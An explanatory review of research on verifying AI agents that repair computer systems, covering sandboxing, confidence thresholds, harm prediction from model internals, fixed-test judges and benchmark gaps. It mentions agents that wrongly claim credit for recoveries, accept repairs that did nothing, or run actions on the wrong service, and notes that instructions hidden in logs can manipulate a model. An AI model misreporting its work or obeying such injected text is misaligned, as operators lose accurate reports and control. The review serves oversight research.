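Much of the improvement came from limiting the model to five kinds of action. The sandbox and the confidence rule reduced the harm further, but GuardedAct also sent more than a third of its actions to people. The study did not measure how many of those actions would have been harmless. The 500 trials also repeated the same five problems, so they can't show how well the method would handle other problems.

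Operators can change the confidence threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but it also lowered recovery from 94% to 65% and raised the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80%. It is unclear how much the confidence rule contributes. Removing it lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, yet lowering the threshold from the usual 0.6 to 0.3, where the rule stops only 5% of actions, raised recovery.

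In GuardedAct's trials, recovery meant that latency was within 20% of its level before the incident and less than 1% of requests failed, in three consecutive checks ten seconds apart. But one of the five faults was a memory leak, and a restart that cleared the memory without fixing the leak could easily pass a half-minute check. Cai and colleagues also note that GuardedAct may run an action on the wrong service if the action looks safe in the sandbox.

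### Predicting harm from the model's own signals

A language model's internal calculations may contain signs that its next command is bad. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (Labarta, Pahde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NetArena, a benchmark in which agents can issue up to ten commands to repair a simulated computer network of one router and six other machines. Ten models with publicly available weights made a total of 4,500 attempts.

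To find out which commands did harm, Labarta and colleagues built an exact model of the network and replayed every attempt. They counted how many parts were broken before and after each command and calculated

value = broken parts before − broken parts after − 1

A command that repairs one part scores 0, one that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks something scores −2 or less. Every command therefore has a known correct answer, which is almost never true in a production system. The same command can help or harm depending on the state of the network, so a list of forbidden commands wouldn't be enough.

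They then trained simple statistical models to predict whether the number of broken parts would rise within three commands, counting the one about to run. One version used only what an outside observer could see: the command, the visible state of the network and the agent's stated confidence. It missed 15.5% of the harmful cases. A version that used how strongly different parts of the language model contributed to the command missed 9.5%.

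False alarms also matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 commands lead to harm, and both versions wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. The better version would catch about 45 harmful commands and the other about 42, but each would also block 190 harmless ones. Labarta and colleagues also found that the advantage was smaller for fault types missing from the training data. They have not yet used the predictions to stop an agent.

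The researchers also trained a second language model on the same task and used it as a judge. It was best at predicting the immediate effect of a command and became less accurate further ahead. It also takes the most computation, because another model has to read every command. The internal signals take less, but using them requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell the use of their models usually don't provide.

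### Accepting repairs that did nothing

A system that predicts a command's effects before running it still needs to check the results afterward. *From Sensors to Silicon* found that removing this check raised the share of accepted recoveries that were false from 1.1% to 7.4%. The test used a single circuit board running image-recognition programs, and the controller was not a language model.

The controller accepts a repair only if it passes three tests. First, the service must be within its limits for speed, energy use, quality of results and remaining risk, though this might happen because the disturbance ended by itself. Second, the requested setting must be active, though a useless command would also pass this test. Third, there must be a sign that this repair had its intended effect, such as good data arriving from the backup sensor after a switch.

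The 7.4% depends on the mix of deliberately ineffective commands that the experimenters chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real agents mistake a failed repair for a success. The study also largely defines a false recovery as one that fails the controller's own tests, so removing those tests was almost certain to look harmful. A separate measurement of whether the service had recovered would have been more convincing.

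Checking takes time even on one circuit board, where switching to another sensor took 28 milliseconds and confirming that the switch had worked took 132. In 9.8% of disturbances, the controller handed over to a person or went into a safe state because its confidence was too low to act. A simpler controller that always applied the usual repair for the most likely cause did this in 2.6% of cases, but 8.7% of its recoveries were false.

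### A separate program that keeps score

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes agent-breakage, a framework in which fixed programs, rather than the agent, judge the agent's work. The framework introduces a known fault into a system that runs on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for managing containers. The programs then check written conditions for when the fault counts as repaired and when the agent has caused new damage. A condition can require good readings for a continuous period, so one lucky reading isn't enough to meet it.

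Another program saves the state of the system before the agent makes certain changes. It watches the service for the next few seconds and automatically reverses the change if the service gets worse. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. After two reversals, the next attempt has to wait for a person. A few seconds is long enough to catch a crash but not a slow leak.

The framework's score gives 20% for detecting the fault, 30% for the diagnosis, 30% for the repair and 20% for causing no new damage. An agent that correctly diagnoses a fault but takes no action can score 70%. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent make repairs should look at the repair and damage scores separately. The framework also lets users treat a condition as passed when the monitoring system is unreachable, which would be dangerous in production.

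Odmark and colleagues used agent-breakage to test whether an agent does better when it can look up its past incidents, as Azure SRE Agent did before its restart. Production records had suggested a 19% improvement. But the agent could find a relevant past incident only when it had already dealt with something similar, and those cases were probably easier. When the researchers gave the agent the same faults with and without access to its past incidents, the difference shrank to 3.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to +9.6 points, so access may still help a little.

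They also found that small tests exaggerated the benefit. For a fault that slowed the processor, the records appeared to raise the score by 17 points when three runs with them were compared with three without. With 20 runs each, the gain was 9 points, and with 40 the score was 3 points lower with the records. Scores for the same fault typically varied by 10 to 16 points from run to run, so the error in comparing three runs with three was about as large as the effect they were measuring.

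One fault was in the framework itself, whose database of past incidents sometimes returned nothing even when it contained dozens of good matches. Odmark and colleagues noticed because runs that should have been identical gave very different results, much as an A/A test reveals a faulty comparison.

### Little evidence for agents that can act

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 operations systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could choose what to investigate but couldn't change anything, and two could make changes without fresh approval. Zhao and colleagues graded the evidence for each system, from tests on prepared data up to controlled comparisons in production. Neither of the two that could make changes had evidence of the top grade.

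The two were STRATUS, which has benchmark results, and Nissist, which follows written troubleshooting guides. Nissist's main evidence is a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Of all the work in the review, including older systems without language models, only Narya had a controlled comparison of results in production. This was possible partly because Narya's actions were few and limited.

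Zhao and colleagues found that the more authority an agent has to act, the less evidence there is about how well it works. Advice is easy to test on old incidents because the engineers' diagnosis is on record, but a repair has to run before anyone knows what it does, and a bad one can harm customers. Their review left out systems known only from marketing, so it can't show how well commercial agents perform.

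### What the benchmarks leave out

In the NetArena tests, the share of networks repaired ranged from 18% for the weakest model to 77% for Gemma-4-31B. But in 12% to 15% of the scenarios, the supposed fault caused no connection problem, and the benchmark counted the network as repaired from the start. Without those scenarios, the weakest model's score falls to 7% and Gemma's to 73%. The models tested were fairly small, so the strongest current ones may well do better.

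In benchmarks with deliberately introduced faults, the experimenters know the right answer, but verification is easier than in production. Usually there is one fault or a known combination, no other team is releasing software, and traffic has no lunchtime peak. The fault normally stays until somebody repairs it, whereas roughly one in five incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services ended without a repair. An agent that attributes every recovery to its own action would therefore look much more reliable in such a benchmark than it is.

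These studies don't include a false rollback rate among their main results. STRATUS, GuardedAct and the controller in *From Sensors to Silicon* all undo or hold back some actions, but their success rates don't measure how many of those actions were harmless. A benchmark could measure this by including harmless changes during ordinary fluctuations and counting how often the agent undoes them. It could also include useless repairs followed by a natural recovery, and count how often the agent reports success.

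These tests would have to be larger than most existing ones. An agent that undid none of 13 harmless changes could still have a false rollback rate of about 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test would need about 300 harmless changes, with the agent undoing none of them.

### Should the agent that acted also judge?

An agent that judges its own repair can easily make the same mistake twice. If it wrongly thinks full memory is slowing payments, it will restart the service and then check the memory. A test written before the repair would check the payments. Du and colleagues therefore insist that an agent's claim to have finished must not replace the record of what it executed.

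Operators can also measure a fixed test's error rates by running it on data from hours when nobody changed anything. The test applies the same standard to every attempt, and the agent's arguments can't make a weak result pass. An attacker may be able to manipulate a language model that reads logs by hiding instructions in them. Zhao and colleagues recommend treating all such data as untrusted.

A fixed test covers only the problems its designers anticipated. For example, Azure's monitoring misclassified errors from the GPT-5.2 servers as customer mistakes. A model that read the error messages might have noticed that many customers had started getting the same error at the same time. It could also connect a new kind of complaint with a repair made an hour earlier, even if no metric tracked that complaint.

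A second model helps as a judge only if it has different information from the first. Two copies of the same model that read the same logs will often misunderstand them in the same way. Zhao and colleagues argue that adding agents is worthwhile when it creates independent evidence. For example, the judge could start from customers' requests without seeing the first agent's explanation.

It is probably safest to let the fixed test decide and allow the model to raise objections. The model shouldn't be able to approve a repair that failed the test. The earlier procedure checks 1,000 interventions and keeps 931 harmless and 2 harmful ones. If a model reviewed all 933 and objected to half of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, it would find one more harmful intervention and raise about 93 false objections.

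If every objection led to a rollback, the loss from the 93 false ones would far exceed the 20 units saved by catching the harmful intervention. Following up an objection is worthwhile only if the resulting loss is less than about a fifth of that from a false rollback. Watching the service for another hour or running one more test chosen by the model might meet that limit. If the same objection keeps proving right, engineers can turn it into a fixed test.
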